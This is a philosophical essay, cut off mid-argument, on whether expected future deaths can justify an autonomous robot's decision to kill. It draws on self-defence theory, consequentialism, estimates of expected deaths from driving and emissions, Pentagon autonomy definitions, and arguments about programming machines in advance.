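# Can expected future deaths justify a machine's decision to kill?

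## Expected deaths, and the reasons that can justify killing

Expected deaths express a risk to life as one number, calculated by multiplying the deaths each possible event would cause by its probability and adding the results. A 1% chance of a fire that would kill 200 people is two expected deaths. Using this number to make decisions becomes contentious when the only way to lower it is to kill someone, and more so when a machine does the calculation and acts on it.

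Suppose a security robot is watching a man outside a crowded building. Its software estimates a 30% chance that he is about to kill five people and a 70% chance that he will harm nobody. The robot can stop him only by killing him. If it waits, expected deaths are 0.3 × 5 = 1.5. If it kills him, he dies for certain and the five live, so expected deaths are 1. The expected-deaths rule is to kill a person if and only if doing so lowers the total number of expected deaths, including the target's own. Killing the man lowers expected deaths by 0.5, so the rule requires it. With five people at risk, it would require killing him at any probability above 20%.

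If the 30% is accurate and the robots wait in a hundred such encounters, about 150 people die, in 30 massacres. If the robots shoot, 100 men die, so shooting saves about 50 lives on balance. About 70 of those men are false positives, people whom the software classed as threats but who would have hurt no one.

A calculation of expected deaths leaves out what the man has done. The same 30% chance could describe a gunman aiming a rifle that usually jams or a man on a bench who resembles earlier attackers. The calculation also compares only killing and waiting, so it omits alternatives such as locking a door or shouting a warning unless someone adds them. Nor does it show who made the estimate. In *Justifying Harm*, the philosopher David Rodin (2011) argues that self-defence is morally risky because defenders must act quickly, have a stake in the outcome, and often lack the information to judge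 with confidence. A robot has no life of its own to protect, which may remove one source of bias, but its owners still have interests and its software still works quickly and on partial information.

### Results and constraints

The expected-deaths rule is a form of consequentialism, the view that acts or rules are right or wrong only because of how good their results are. John Stuart Mill's utilitarian version, which the London Review of Books quotes in *On What Matters*, makes actions right in proportion as they tend to promote happiness. The expected-deaths rule is cruder because it counts only deaths.

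An act consequentialist assesses each act separately, and would break a promise to a friend if that would do slightly more good than keeping it. A rule consequentialist asks which rule would do the most good if people generally followed it, and would probably keep the promise, because life goes badly where nobody can rely on anyone's word. They can also disagree about the robot, because shooting this man may have the better expected result even if a general practice of shooting such men would not.

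Rodin grants that a strict act utilitarian may need to know only the size and probability of the harms on each side, but he thinks commonsense morality needs more. He gives the example of a man who is about to cancel his bank order to Oxfam, so that several destitute people will die. Killing him before he reaches the bank would save lives on balance, but few people would accept it. A consequentialist can reply that how a harm comes about also affects how bad it is, so a killing is worse than a death somebody fails to prevent. Rodin thinks the richer forms of consequentialism do say this, but anyone who accepts it is no longer judging by the number of expected deaths alone.

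Other philosophers explain the Oxfam case with a constraint, which is a ban on a kind of act that holds even when breaking it would have better results. An example from English law is *R v Dudley and Stephens* (1884), in which two shipwrecked sailors killed and ate the cabin boy. Rodin notes that the court denied them a justification even though it was reasonable to suppose that everyone aboard would otherwise have died. Many constraints are also agent-relative, which means that each agent must not do the act himself but is not required to minimise how often anyone does it. Under an agent-relative constraint against murder, a person may not commit one murder to prevent two by other people.

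### Liability and lesser evil

Apart from strict pacifists, people who accept a constraint on killing permit some killing in self-defence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) starts with a man whose attacker is trying to kill him out of jealousy, and who can survive only by throwing a grenade at the attacker. Throwing the grenade saves no lives on balance, because one person dies either way. It is permissible because the attacker is liable to defensive harm, meaning that the harm would not wrong him, usually because of something he has done. He has no complaint against his victim and no claim to compensation, and he may not fight back.

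Numbers matter much less to liability than to the expected-deaths rule. If fifty villains attack one innocent person, Rodin argues, each of them is liable, because liability depends on how each attacker compares with the victim, not on the attackers' combined number. A villain who is also a surgeon, with five patients depending on him, is liable too. Under the expected-deaths rule, a robot would have to stand by while five men killed one woman, since shooting them would kill five people to save one. So following the rule can lead a robot to wrongly spare people as well as wrongly kill them. Many philosophers do doubt that a victim may kill any number of attackers, particularly when the attackers are not fully to blame, but they have not settled how to derive a limit.

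A lesser-evil justification applies to harming people who keep their right not to be harmed. In the standard example, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander can turn it onto a side-track where it will kill one workman, who has done nothing to lose his rights. If the bystander may turn the trolley, it is because doing so averts far more harm than it causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that a small net gain is not enough. It also reports a widespread intuition that somebody owes compensation to the people harmed.

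The two justifications give different answers when the target is innocent. In a case adapted from the philosopher Jeff McMahan, the man outside the building is innocent, but there is a 30% chance that a terrorist has rigged his phone so that his next call will set off a bomb and kill five people. The man knows nothing about it, and the robot cannot warn him.

McMahan bases liability on moral responsibility for an unjust threat, and he holds that a caller like this one is not liable because the caller has no reason to suspect that his phone endangers anybody. The caller would be just as innocent with 5,000 people near the bomb as with five. A lesser-evil justification does depend on the number of people at risk, because the caller keeps his right not to be killed, but a large enough number may outweigh it. Expected deaths of 1.5 against 1 fall far short of the required disparity, but 1,500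 against 1 might be enough. The guilty surgeon, by contrast, is liable even though killing him is not the lesser evil.

Rodin would be stricter about the caller. He allows that one may intentionally burn an acre of someone's land to keep a wildfire from burning five, but denies that one may intentionally kill an innocent person to save five others. Outside invented cases, he finds it extremely difficult to name any justified intentional killing of someone who was not liable and would otherwise have lived. Part of his explanation is that a landowner, unlike a dead person, can be compensated. The trolley case is not a counterexample, because the workman's death is a side effect, whereas the robot would be aiming at the caller.

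Philosophers disagree about whether it is always wrong to kill a person who innocently poses a threat. Judith Jarvis Thomson imagined a man blown by the wind down a well, toward somebody trapped at the bottom. She argued that the trapped person may kill the falling man, who would otherwise violate that person's right not to be killed. Her critics answer that a falling stone would then violate rights too. Michael Otsuka argues that the falling man is no more responsible for the danger than a bystander is, and should have the same protection. On Thomson's view, the caller would seem to be liable to be killed as well, but only if his phone really is rigged. In the other 70% of cases he threatens nobody, so her argument does not apply to him.

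Other philosophers think the person in the well may favour her own life over the falling man's, even though he is not liable. This does little to justify killing by a robot that guards strangers, because the permission belongs to the person under threat and perhaps to those close to her. Philosophers disagree about whether she can pass it to a third party.

### Necessity and proportionality

Killing a liable attacker must still be necessary, which means that no less harmful act would avert the threat just as well. If breaking the attacker's arm would save the victim, the victim may not kill him. Necessity is harder to judge when the less harmful act is also less likely to work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy judges that killing still counts as necessary if it has a 0.9 chance of saving the victim and breaking the attacker's arm has a 0.1 chance. If breaking his arm has a 0.7 chance,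 perhaps killing him is no longer necessary.

The expected-deaths rule can account for part of the necessity requirement if someone enters the alternatives. Suppose the robot can lock a door, with a 70% chance of stopping the man. Locking it leaves 0.3 × 1.5 = 0.45 expected deaths, which is better than the one certain death from shooting. If the lock works only 10% of the time, the figure is 1.35, and shooting is again the better option under the rule. But the rule counts only deaths, so it doesn't distinguish between a bruise and a lifelong injury. It also takes the list of options as given. A defender who throws away his Taser and then pleads that he had only a gun has probably failed the necessity requirement, and the same plausibly goes for one who expected the attack and deliberately left the Taser at home. A company that sends out a robot with only a gun is in a similar position.

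Proportionality requires that the harm inflicted not be too great for the harm averted. A woman about to be slapped over some spilled tomato juice may not use a flamethrower, even if nothing else would stop the slap. How much harm is too much depends on who suffers it. McMahan calls the test for harm to liable people narrow proportionality and the test for harm to everyone else wide proportionality. If a victim's grenade would hit both his attacker and a passer-by, quite serious harm to the attacker can be proportionate, but harm to the passer-by needs a much greater good to justify it. The expected-deaths rule gives harm to both men the same weight. Probability may also matter less than the rule assumes. Rodin thinks it permissible to kill someone who is forcing another person to play Russian roulette with one loaded chamber in ten, although the killing causes one expected death and prevents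 only 0.1.

### The facts, the evidence and the rule to build in

In another of McMahan's cases, a homeowner has seen on the news that a murderer has escaped from the local prison. The murderer's innocent identical twin, whose car has broken down, rings her doorbell to ask to use a phone. She mistakes him for the murderer and aims her shotgun at him. Shooting him would be wrong given the facts, because he threatens nobody, but it may not be wrong given her evidence.

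In *On What Matters*, Derek Parfit gave these judgements separate names. As *Not knowing everything that matters* in The Philosophers' Magazine explains them, an act is wrong in the fact-relative sense if it would be wrong in the ordinary sense for someone who knew all the morally relevant facts. It is wrong in the evidence-relative sense if it would be wrong for someone who believed what the available evidence gives decisive reasons to believe, and whose beliefs were true.

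The robot fits this scheme less well than the homeowner does. Her evidence supports a definite, though false, belief. A 30% estimate gives nobody decisive reason to believe that the man will kill; if anything, it is a reason to expect that he won't. According to an argument in The Philosophers' Magazine, it makes no sense to ask what someone ought to do "given only" that she made a promise, because whether a promise binds depends on other facts, such as whether she made it freely. The same problem seems to arise if we ask what a robot ought to do given only a 30% chance of five deaths. The answer depends on what the man is doing and why the estimate is 30%.

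Most philosophical work on defensive harm is about what is permissible given the facts, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, though work on evidence and uncertainty is growing. The grenade and trolley cases stipulate who is attacking and who will die. A robot can only estimate these facts, so verdicts about those cases do not carry over directly to it.

Choosing a rule for a machine that will act many times is a further question. A homeowner who misjudges a stranger makes one mistake, whereas a fault in the robot's software recurs in every copy. Suppose the software reports a 30% risk when the true frequency is 10%. Over 1,000 encounters, about 500 people would die if the robots waited and 1,000 if they shot, so a rule meant to save lives would double the deaths. Nobody could detect the error from the robots' own record, because nobody can observe what the men they shot would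 have done. People would also adapt to the rule, and anyone who learned how the software scores strangers could get an enemy killed by making him look dangerous. It may therefore be right, on the evidence, to kill in a particular case and still be wrong to build a machine that kills in every case that looks the same to it.

### What makes a machine autonomous

Here, a machine is autonomous if it selects and carries out a lethal act without a person approving that act. The robot is still autonomous if, a year earlier, an engineer set its threshold at 20%, because he approved a policy rather than the killing of this man.

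The Pentagon's definition is close to this one. Its Directive 3000.09 covers a weapon that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", as DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) reported. A weapon still counts as autonomous if its operator can override it. The 2012 text said "human operator", but the Pentagon dropped the word "human" in 2023, as Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) pointed out. The Congressional Research Service finds no definition that international forums agree on, and it notes that the American categories depend on the operator's role, not on how sophisticated the technology is.

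The same machine can therefore count as autonomous or semi-autonomous, depending on how people use it. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes defence company Anduril's Altius drones, which can find and track targets by themselves. According to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, an operator still makes the final decision to engage, which makes the drones semi-autonomous in use. The directive's wording may change, because a 2026 White House memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update the directive.

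In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a revision of US targeting doctrine that describes future systems in which AI initiates actions while people monitor them, according to a Bloomberg report published by NDTV, *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets, but the revised doctrine states that the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems.

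## An ordinary driver and an average emitter: must possible harms be set against possible benefits?

The man outside the building had a 30% chance of killing five people. Most people have some chance of killing somebody, though usually a far smaller one, and the expected-deaths rule applies to them too. Official statistics and climate models allow a rough estimate of the expected deaths from two everyday activities, driving and burning fossil fuels.

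### A lifetime of driving

NHTSA, the federal road-safety agency, counted 39,254 American road deaths in 2024 (*Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024*, 2026). That total includes drivers who ran off the road and killed only themselves. The dead were 24,636 drivers and motorcycle riders, 6,065 passengers, and 8,553 pedestrians, cyclists and others outside a vehicle.

The estimate of other people killed includes all the pedestrians, cyclists and passengers. The drivers are harder to assign, because the tables do not show who caused each crash. Crashes between two or more vehicles killed 17,222 people in or on vehicles. If about 80% of them were drivers, as in the group as a whole, then about 13,800 drivers died this way. If the other driver was at fault in half of these cases, about 6,900 drivers died through somebody else's driving. The total is 8,553 + 6,065 + 6,900, or roughly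 21,500 people.

The United States had 240 million licensed drivers in 2024, according to the Federal Highway Administration's *Our Nation's Highways 2026* (2026). The average driver therefore killed about 0.00009 other people that year. Over sixty years of driving at the same rate, that is about 0.0054 deaths per driver, or one death for every 186 drivers.

The guess about fault makes little difference. Even if drivers shared responsibility equally for every road death, including the deaths of people who crashed alone, the lifetime figure would be only 0.0098. Deaths are also falling. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* puts that year's deaths at 36,640, which would lower the lifetime estimate to about 0.005.

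Killing a new driver would therefore cause one death and prevent about a two-hundredth of one. The rule would require killing only someone who was about 186 times as dangerous as the average driver over a whole lifetime. Most drivers are probably safer than average, since 30% of road deaths in 2024 occurred in crashes involving a driver over the alcohol limit. Figures like these cannot settle whether even a careful driver becomes liable to defensive harm when his car goes out of control.

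### A lifetime of emissions

The philosopher John Nolt made a comparable estimate for greenhouse gases in 2011, which Kawall (2011) describes in *Future Harms and Current Offspring*. Nolt estimated that the emissions of an average American born in 1960 would make up one two-billionth of all the greenhouse gases contributing to climate change by 2040. He supposed that climate change might cause two billion people to suffer or die over the next thousand years. One two-billionth of two billion is one, so he held the average American responsible for the suffering or death of one person. This is less than one expected death, because some of the two billion would suffer but survive.

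Kawall objects to the last step. Suppose an evil genius makes you choose between giving one person a lethal dose of poison and dividing the same dose among two billion people. The two options are equivalent under Nolt's arithmetic, but the first would kill someone and the second would probably harm no one.

The divided poison is harmless partly because nobody else is adding any. If two billion people had each already swallowed nearly a lethal dose, one more dose spread among them might well kill somebody. Kawall accepts that emissions do harm in conjunction with other people's emissions, and he admits in a note that this makes the analogy imperfect. His example still shows that dividing a total by the number of contributors can give the wrong answer. It would be better to ask how many more people die if one person's emissions are added to everyone else's.

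In *The mortality cost of carbon*, Bressler (2021) estimated that number with an economic model of the climate. He added one tonne of carbon dioxide in 2020 to a future in which the world warms by 4.1°C, and counted the extra temperature-related deaths up to 2100. His central estimate was 0.000226 deaths per tonne. An average American emits 1,276 tonnes over a lifetime, which would cause 0.29 deaths if all of it entered the atmosphere in 2020. For an average person worldwide, who emits 347 tonnes, the figure is 0.08.

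These estimates have a wide range, from about 0.87 deaths caused by the average American at Bressler's high estimate to −0.22 at his low one. A negative number means that the extra emissions would prevent deaths on balance, as they might if milder winters saved more people than hotter summers killed. If the world cut emissions fast enough to limit warming to 2.4°C, the central estimate for an American would fall to about 0.14, because in Bressler's model each further bit of warming does more damage when the planet is already hot.

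A person's share of the deaths in that model also depends heavily on whether the deaths are averaged over all emissions. The model projects 83 million deaths by 2100 in the hotter future. Nolt's fraction, one two-billionth, would make the average American responsible for about 0.04 of them. Bressler instead counts the deaths added when the average American's emissions are added to everyone else's, and his figure is about seven times as large. The comparison is rough because Nolt and Bressler counted emissions over different periods, but one would expect such a gap if the last tonnes emitted do more damage than the first. Other estimates of total deaths are much larger. Pearce and Parncutt (2023), in *Quantifying Global Greenhouse Gas Emissions in Human Deaths to Guide Energy Policy*, discuss an estimate of about a billion deaths over a century, and Nolt's fraction of that is 0.5.

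| Person and method | Expected deaths |
|---|---|
| Ordinary American driver, other people killed | 0.005 |
| The same driver, with an equal share of all road deaths | 0.01 |
| Average person worldwide, added emissions (Bressler) | 0.08 |
| Average American, added emissions (Bressler) | 0.29 (−0.22 to 0.87) |
| Average American, share of 83 million deaths | 0.04 |
| Average American, share of a billion deaths | 0.5 |
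| Average American, Nolt's estimate | 1, counting suffering as well as deaths |

Broome (2021), in *How much harm does each of us do?*, tentatively calculates that an average American's emissions shorten other people's lives by six or seven years in total if the world responds very weakly to climate change, and by about half a year if it responds moderately strongly. If a typical person killed on the road loses forty years of life, the higher figure is about a sixth of a road death.

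So an average emitter stays below one expected death on every method except Nolt's, which also counts harms other than death. Some people exceed that level. At Bressler's central rate, one death corresponds to 4,434 tonnes, the lifetime emissions of three and a half average Americans, and a rich person who flies constantly could emit that much. Only his future emissions would count, since killing him cannot undo past ones.

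### Should his possible benefits count too?

A natural objection to all these figures is that they cover only the harm a person might do. A rule that counts his possible future harms should count his possible future benefits, and everyone else's harms, in the same way. This objection seems to have no established name, so this report uses "symmetry objection" for three different versions of it.

In the first version, a person who may cause deaths may also prevent them. Rodin's villainous surgeon is an example. The expected-deaths rule can accommodate this, since future rescues affect the total as much as future killings do. The rule would not justify killing a paramedic who is expected to kill 0.005 people with her car and save twenty at work.

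This is harder to apply in practice because the available records include government counts of the people drivers kill, but not the people who live because a driver delivered insulin on time. Software that learns from these records will therefore tend to overestimate how dangerous people are on balance. It could also overestimate how much good someone does. If another paramedic would have taken the job and saved the same twenty people, killing this one would not lead to twenty more deaths.

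Counting benefits creates a worse problem when the person really is a murderer. Suppose a surgeon saves ten patients a year whom no colleague could have saved, and secretly murders one patient a year. A robot finds her about to smother her next victim and can stop her only by shooting her. Shooting her would prevent one murder a year, but the ten patients she would have saved each year would die. Under the rule, the robot should let her continue. The rule therefore seems to permit her murders because of her skill, and it would permit more of them if she saved more patients.

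Counting only harms would avoid this result, but it would condemn people it shouldn't. An honest surgeon who takes on desperate cases might save twenty patients a year and lose two to complications of her operations. If we counted only the deaths she causes, she would rank as more dangerous than the murderer. The relevant difference is that the murderer is liable to defensive harm and the honest surgeon is not, and neither way of counting includes it.

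A consequentialist could reply that the police could arrest the murderer or the hospital could make her operate under guard, and that patients would stop going to hospitals that protected killers. These replies work in most realistic cases. But if shooting is the only way to stop her and nobody would ever learn that the robot had let her continue, they fail, and the rule would still protect her.

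### If everyone is a risk, who escapes assessment?

The second version of the objection starts from the fact that almost everyone has some chance of killing someone, including anyone who drives and the engineers who built the robot. According to this objection, if expected deaths can justify killing, they could justify killing anyone.

The driver figures show that this does not follow. A rule can assess everyone and still condemn hardly anyone without being inconsistent, because killing a person always causes at least one death, and the number of people an ordinary person can be expected to kill is far below one. The rule's use of the same threshold for an engineer as for a stranger is arguably a merit.

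Assessing everyone is also dangerous, though, because even a tiny error rate produces many errors in a large population. Suppose a system assessed all 240 million American drivers and wrongly marked one in 10,000 of them for death. It would kill 24,000 people, more than the 21,500 whom drivers kill in a year. The system would do more harm than good even if it prevented all those road deaths.

The rule also applies to people who have a tiny chance of doing enormous harm. If a virologist has a one-in-a-million chance of releasing a germ that would kill two million people, the expected number of deaths is two, so the rule appears to require killing her, although she will almost certainly harm nobody. Nobody has enough data to tell a one-in-a-million chance from a one-in-ten-million chance, which would reduce the expected deaths to 0.2. Her research might also prevent a pandemic, and that probability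 is no easier to estimate, so a machine that decided to kill her would be relying on little more than a guess.

The machine's makers could be in the same position. The badly calibrated robots described earlier would kill 1,000 people to save 500. If killing one engineer were the only way to stop them, another robot that followed the rule accurately would have to kill her. Normally someone could switch the robots off instead. But the makers cannot exempt themselves in principle without giving up the claim that only expected deaths matter.

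### Effects that nobody can foresee

The third version of the objection concerns the distant future. If a robot kills a driver, it also prevents the births of her possible descendants, who might have included a tyrant or the inventor of a vaccine. There is no more reason to expect one than the other, so the objection holds that remote harms and benefits cancel out and that remote harms therefore cannot justify a machine's decision to kill.

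Philosophers have discussed these effects mainly as a problem for consequentialism in general. In *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), James Lenman imagines a bandit in what is now southern Germany, around 100 BC, who spares a pregnant woman who is a distant ancestor of Adolf Hitler. Killing or conceiving someone changes who exists in later generations, so the foreseeable effects of such an act are a tiny part of its total effects. Lenman concludes that we don't know most of the facts that are supposed to make our acts right or wrong. He is unpersuaded by the reply that the unknown effects cancel, because having no idea which of two outcomes is likelier is not the same as having evidence that they are equally likely.

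Hilary Greaves defends the reply for some cases in *Cluelessness* (2016). Helping an old woman across the road delays the traffic slightly, and may eventually change which children people conceive. For any story in which helping leads to a catastrophe, there is an equally plausible one in which not helping does, so Greaves thinks it is reasonable to ignore such effects. She contrasts these cases with complex ones, in which there are specific reasons to expect large effects in both directions and no obvious way to weigh them. Her main example is a charity that prevents malaria deaths, since saving children may affect the later size of the population, which could be good or bad.

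Her distinction sorts these cases fairly well. The possible crimes of a driver's great-grandchildren are a simple case, and a machine should ignore them. The chance that she will run over a pedestrian does not cancel out, because there is no comparable evidence that her driving will save one. Nor does the chance that a man aiming a rifle at a crowd will kill people. One of his victims might have become a tyrant, but that is a reason to disregard the victims' remote effects while still counting their deaths.

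Emissions fall somewhere in between. They cause deaths through a specific mechanism, so it would be wrong to treat the direction of the harm as unknown. But *Global health 2050*, a 2024 report on premature death, gives several reasons why the size of the harm is hard to estimate. Climate change affects health through many routes at once, people may adapt to heat in ways that past data do not show, and there is little precedent for abrupt changes in the climate system or for the wars and mass migration that warming might set off. Even if 0.29 is the best estimate available, it can still be a poor basis for killing anybody.

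### What to count, and for how long

Suppose a young man will produce another 5,000 tonnes of emissions in his lifetime, mostly from private flights. That is about four times an average American's lifetime total, and at Bressler's central rate it would cause 1.13 deaths. The rule appears to require killing him, but that depends on several choices that someone has to make before the machine calculates anything.

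The first choice is whether to count gross or net harm. If the man will also save one life by giving money to a hospital, his net total is 0.13 expected deaths. The case of the murderous surgeon illustrates a drawback of counting net harm, but a consequentialist has little reason to ignore a benefit just because it comes from a dangerous person.

The word "deaths" also needs defining. Everyone dies eventually, so over a long enough period killing the young man adds no deaths. The rule must count premature deaths, and anyone applying it must then decide whether losing sixty years is worse than losing ten. If the man would have lived sixty more years and the victims of heat would each have lived ten more, killing him takes away sixty years of life and saves about eleven, so the rule would favor killing him if it counted deaths but not if it counted years.

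Whether the robot kills the young man also depends on the year in which the count stops. In Bressler's model, a million extra tonnes cause five deaths between 2046 and 2050 and forty between 2096 and 2100. Leaving out the last five years would lower his total from 1.13 to 0.93, and a robot following the rule would spare him. Extending the count past 2100 would probably raise his total. The count could also include his descendants. Kawall suggests that a couple who have one child fewer may prevent the existence of forty future people, one in each generation for forty generations, along with all their emissions. Kawall is recommending smaller families, but a robot that used the same accounting would judge nearly every childless person to be dangerous.

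The estimate also depends on whether we use the man's average or marginal effect. Nolt's method uses the average, which would make his share of 83 million deaths about 0.16. A consequentialist should prefer the marginal figure, which measures what would change if this man stopped emitting. Even that figure is not quite right, because what matters is the effect of killing him, and his heirs may spend his fortune on flights of their own. The marginal figure would also become too high if machines applied the rule to everybody like him, because each remaining tonne does less damage as total emissions fall. With strong climate policy, his 5,000 tonnes would cause only about 0.54 deaths.

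Killing him would also have side effects. His friends might retaliate, other people might hide from the robots, and a government might start a war over the death of a citizen. The number of deaths expected from him exceeds one by only 0.13, so a 15% chance of one further death would be enough to reverse the verdict.

Side effects can also count in favour of killing. In *Getting machines to do your dirty work*, Francis and Karhu (2023) imagine a police force that replaces its hostage negotiators with robots programmed to respond to any kidnapping with lethal force, predictably killing both hostages and kidnappers. If would-be kidnappers know this and care about their lives, there may be no more kidnappings. A policy of terrible acts could therefore save lives, as long as the robots never have to carry them out. But the example depends on kidnappers being rational and on robots not mistaking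 a family argument for a kidnapping. Deterrence also doesn't work on people who pose a danger without knowing it.

Finally, anyone applying the rule has to consider remedies short of killing. Taking away a dangerous driver's licence removes most of the risk he poses, and an aviation tax could similarly reduce the risk the young man poses. If it costs $100 to keep a tonne of carbon dioxide out of the air, preventing one expected death costs about $443,000, less than the price of many robots. Bressler calculates that closing an average American coal plant for a year would prevent 904 deaths. Remedies can also harm people. Kawall points out that an ordinary American who tried to live with almost no emissions might lose her job and health care, and he recommends political action to lower everyone's emissions together.

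A careful consequentialist would count net effects, the years of life people lose, and the full consequences of each alternative, as far ahead as there is evidence. The rule would then almost never favour killing a driver or an emitter, but it would no longer be a simple sum that a robot could complete in a few seconds. A robot that leaves out most of these effects has misapplied the consequentialist's rule, even if it multiplies correctly.

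### Would everyone choose the rule in advance?

The best argument for letting machines follow the rule is that it could improve everyone's chance of survival. Suppose Ann, Ben and Carl are each shut in a suitcase, and nobody knows who is in which. Two suitcases are on a railway track and the third is on a footbridge above it. A train will kill the two people on the track unless somebody pushes the third suitcase off the bridge to stop it. Each person has a two-thirds chance of dying if nobody pushes and a one-third chance if somebody does, so all three have reason to want the push. Kacper Kowalczyk uses cases like this in *People in Suitcases* to challenge constraints against killing. People who think it wrong to push a visible man off a bridge have to explain why they would refuse to do what everyone in the suitcases would want.

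Francis and Karhu extend the point to machines. They reject what they call the Reduction to Acts Thesis, the claim that one may program a machine to do something in a given situation if and only if an impartial human would be permitted to do it there. One of their reasons is that a programmer often does not know whom the machine will harm.

In their main example, a medical robot is treating three unconscious patients, Ali, Bianca and Annabelle. Their disease will soon develop into one of three equally likely forms, each of which would kill two of them and spare the third. A drug would cure those two but kill the one who would otherwise have lived. The robot must give the drug to all of them or to none.

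If a doctor knows which patient is safe, giving the drug means killing a healthy person to save two others, and most people would refuse. But if someone must irreversibly program the robot before the disease develops, the drug lowers each patient's risk of death from two-thirds to one-third. Francis and Karhu conclude that programming the robot to give it is permissible.

They support this by imagining the drug split into three, with each version affecting only one person. Ali's version halves his risk, so giving it to him may be justified, just as a dangerous operation might be for an unconscious man with cancer. The same reasoning applies to Bianca and Annabelle. If it is permissible to give each drug separately, it seems permissible to give all three, which has exactly the same effects as giving the original drug.

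The argument carries over to the security robot if everyone has the same chance of being in the crowd and the same chance of looking like an attacker. Suppose a town of 10,000 people will have a hundred encounters like the one outside the building. If 150 people would die when the robots wait and 100 when they shoot, shooting lowers each resident's risk from 1.5% to 1%. Before anyone knows who will be in the crowd or who will look like an attacker, everyone has a reason to vote to let the robots shoot.

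One objection is that the programmer knows the robot will kill somebody whom it would be wrong to kill. If an act would be wrong whichever patient turned out to be the victim, it seems irrational to approve it just because one does not know who the victim will be. Francis and Karhu reply that delivering painkillers for mild headaches adds traffic that will almost certainly kill someone. Many people think that relieving any number of headaches is not worth a known person's life, yet few think the deliveries should stop. This example shows that ordinary morality treats known and unknown victims differently, but not that it is right to do so.

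Johann Frick, another philosopher, has a stricter test. He thinks each stage of a procedure must be justifiable to every person when it happens, even if a machine carries it out. He imagines a doctor who can start an automatic process that picks ten paralysed children by lottery, kills them in medical experiments, and uses the results to cure ninety others. Each child might have reason to accept the gamble beforehand, but Frick thinks the doctor must not start the process, because nobody could justify the experiments to the ten children once the lottery had picked them.

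Francis and Karhu reply that only the people who program and deploy a machine have to justify its actions, because the machine is not a moral agent, and that these people act before the lottery. They argue that the timing is not what makes the case wrong, using the example of a button that kills ten random children at once, after which doctors learn the cure from their bodies. Nobody picks out a living child and then kills him, yet pressing the button seems just as wrong. They suspect that the real objection is to killing children to use their bodies.

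Their reply works best for machines that nobody can interrupt. Many weapons let an operator step in, and an operator who watches a robot aim at a particular man has to decide whether to stop it. Francis and Karhu recognise that it would be odd to program a machine to do something and then feel obliged to prevent it. They suggest limiting their claim to programming that nobody can later override, or treating the earlier choice like a fair lottery whose result people should respect. The first suggestion awkwardly implies that removing a safeguard from the security robot would make the killing easier to justify.

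They also reject the easier argument that a programmer can ignore constraints because the terrible situation will probably never arise. That might be plausible for one car with a 0.01% chance of facing it, but if a company sells 100,000 such cars, the chance that none of them ever faces it is only about 0.0045%.

None of this makes the advance bargain enough to justify killing. Francis and Karhu claim only that an act has some justification if it was in everyone's interest beforehand. They mention a machine that would kill healthy people at random and use their organs to save a larger number. Under some conditions the machine would improve everyone's chance of survival, but most people would still find it abhorrent.

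### People who already know they are at risk

The bargain also depends on people not knowing whether they are more likely than others to be targeted, and often they do know. Suppose everyone in the town knows that the robots' hundred targets will all come from a group of 500 men who resemble earlier attackers. If the robots wait, each of these men has the same 1.5% risk of dying as everyone else. If they shoot, 100 of the 500 die, a risk of 20%. The other 9,500 residents become safer, while the 500 face a much higher risk. Only 30 of the 500 would have attacked anyone, so even a man who knows he is harmless has about a 15% chance of being killed by mistake. That is ten times his risk without the robots, so he has no self-interested reason to accept the rule.

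A defender might go further back and say that before these men were born, nobody knew who would resemble an attacker, and everyone would have accepted the rule then. But a similar argument could be made to almost anyone a robot was about to kill for the greater good, and it would also permit the organ machine. A man facing the robot today can reasonably ask why he should be bound by a bargain he never made and could not have made, since he did not yet exist.

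There is also no clear line between an unknown person and an identified one. The philosopher Caspar Hare imagines noticing a crack in the suitcase on the bridge, with the occupant's ear sticking out. It would be strange if seeing the ear made pushing wrong, and just as strange if closing one's eyes made it permissible. A programmer may not know any target's name, but she may know his age, neighbourhood and criminal record, because her software uses those details.

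As software gets better at predicting from such details who will be dangerous, it becomes easier to work out in advance whom it will kill, and the argument from prior chances gets weaker. A rule that responds only to what people do at the moment, such as aiming a rifle at a crowd, avoids much of this problem, since almost anyone can keep from becoming a target by not aiming one.

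## A person with a small chance of attacking years from now

A robot that waits until someone aims a rifle will not act now against a person who might attack in ten years. That restraint is easy to defend when the only evidence against him is that people like him sometimes turn violent, but harder if he might kill 200 people and nobody will get another chance to stop him.

The philosopher Vallentyne (2011), in *Enforcement Rights Against Non-Culpable Non-Just Intrusion*, defends a principle that can permit force against someone who has a 1% chance of attacking in ten years and no chance of attacking before then. For most risks of that size, the principle would not permit lethal force. But in his *Foreword for the Participants in the Penn Workshop on Targeted Killing*, he concludes that even a small and distant chance of an attack could justify killing if the attack would do enough harm.

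### Harm reduction, necessity and proportionality

Vallentyne's principle, Enforcement, concerns an Agent who is considering force and a Target who may harm her. He counts only harm that results from crossing somebody's rights, and excludes any harm for which the victim will receive the compensation she is owed. He multiplies each harm by its probability, as one does when calculating expected deaths.

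The Agent may use force against the Target if three conditions hold. The first, harm reduction, requires that the force lower the expected harm that other people would do to her without justification, whether or not they are to blame for it. The second, necessity, requires that she have no alternative that protects her at least as well, burdens her no more, infringes nobody else's rights and leaves the Target better off. The third is proportionality, which Vallentyne focuses on most.

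He begins with a Target who is not responsible for the danger. The Target is about to turn on a light and could not have known that the switch will set off a bomb and reduce the Agent's wellbeing by ten units. The Agent has three options.

| Option | Harm to Agent | Harm to Target | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Use heavy force | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Use light force | 1 | 2 | 3 |

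Harm to either of them matters equally here, so the best option is light force, which results in the least total harm. It would do the Target two units of harm, so that is the most the Agent may do to him. She may use light force or do nothing, but she may not use heavy force, even though it would leave her unharmed. If she had a fourth option that left her with five units of harm and him with one, she could take that too. The total of six would not be the smallest, but he would suffer less harm than under light force.

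If the Target is responsible for the danger, Vallentyne raises the limit to the smallest possible total plus the harm the Target would be responsible for if the Agent did nothing. In the example, the limit becomes 3 + 10 = 13. Heavy force has a total of 10, so it becomes permissible. It also passes the necessity test, because light force would leave the Agent with one unit of harm that heavy force avoids.

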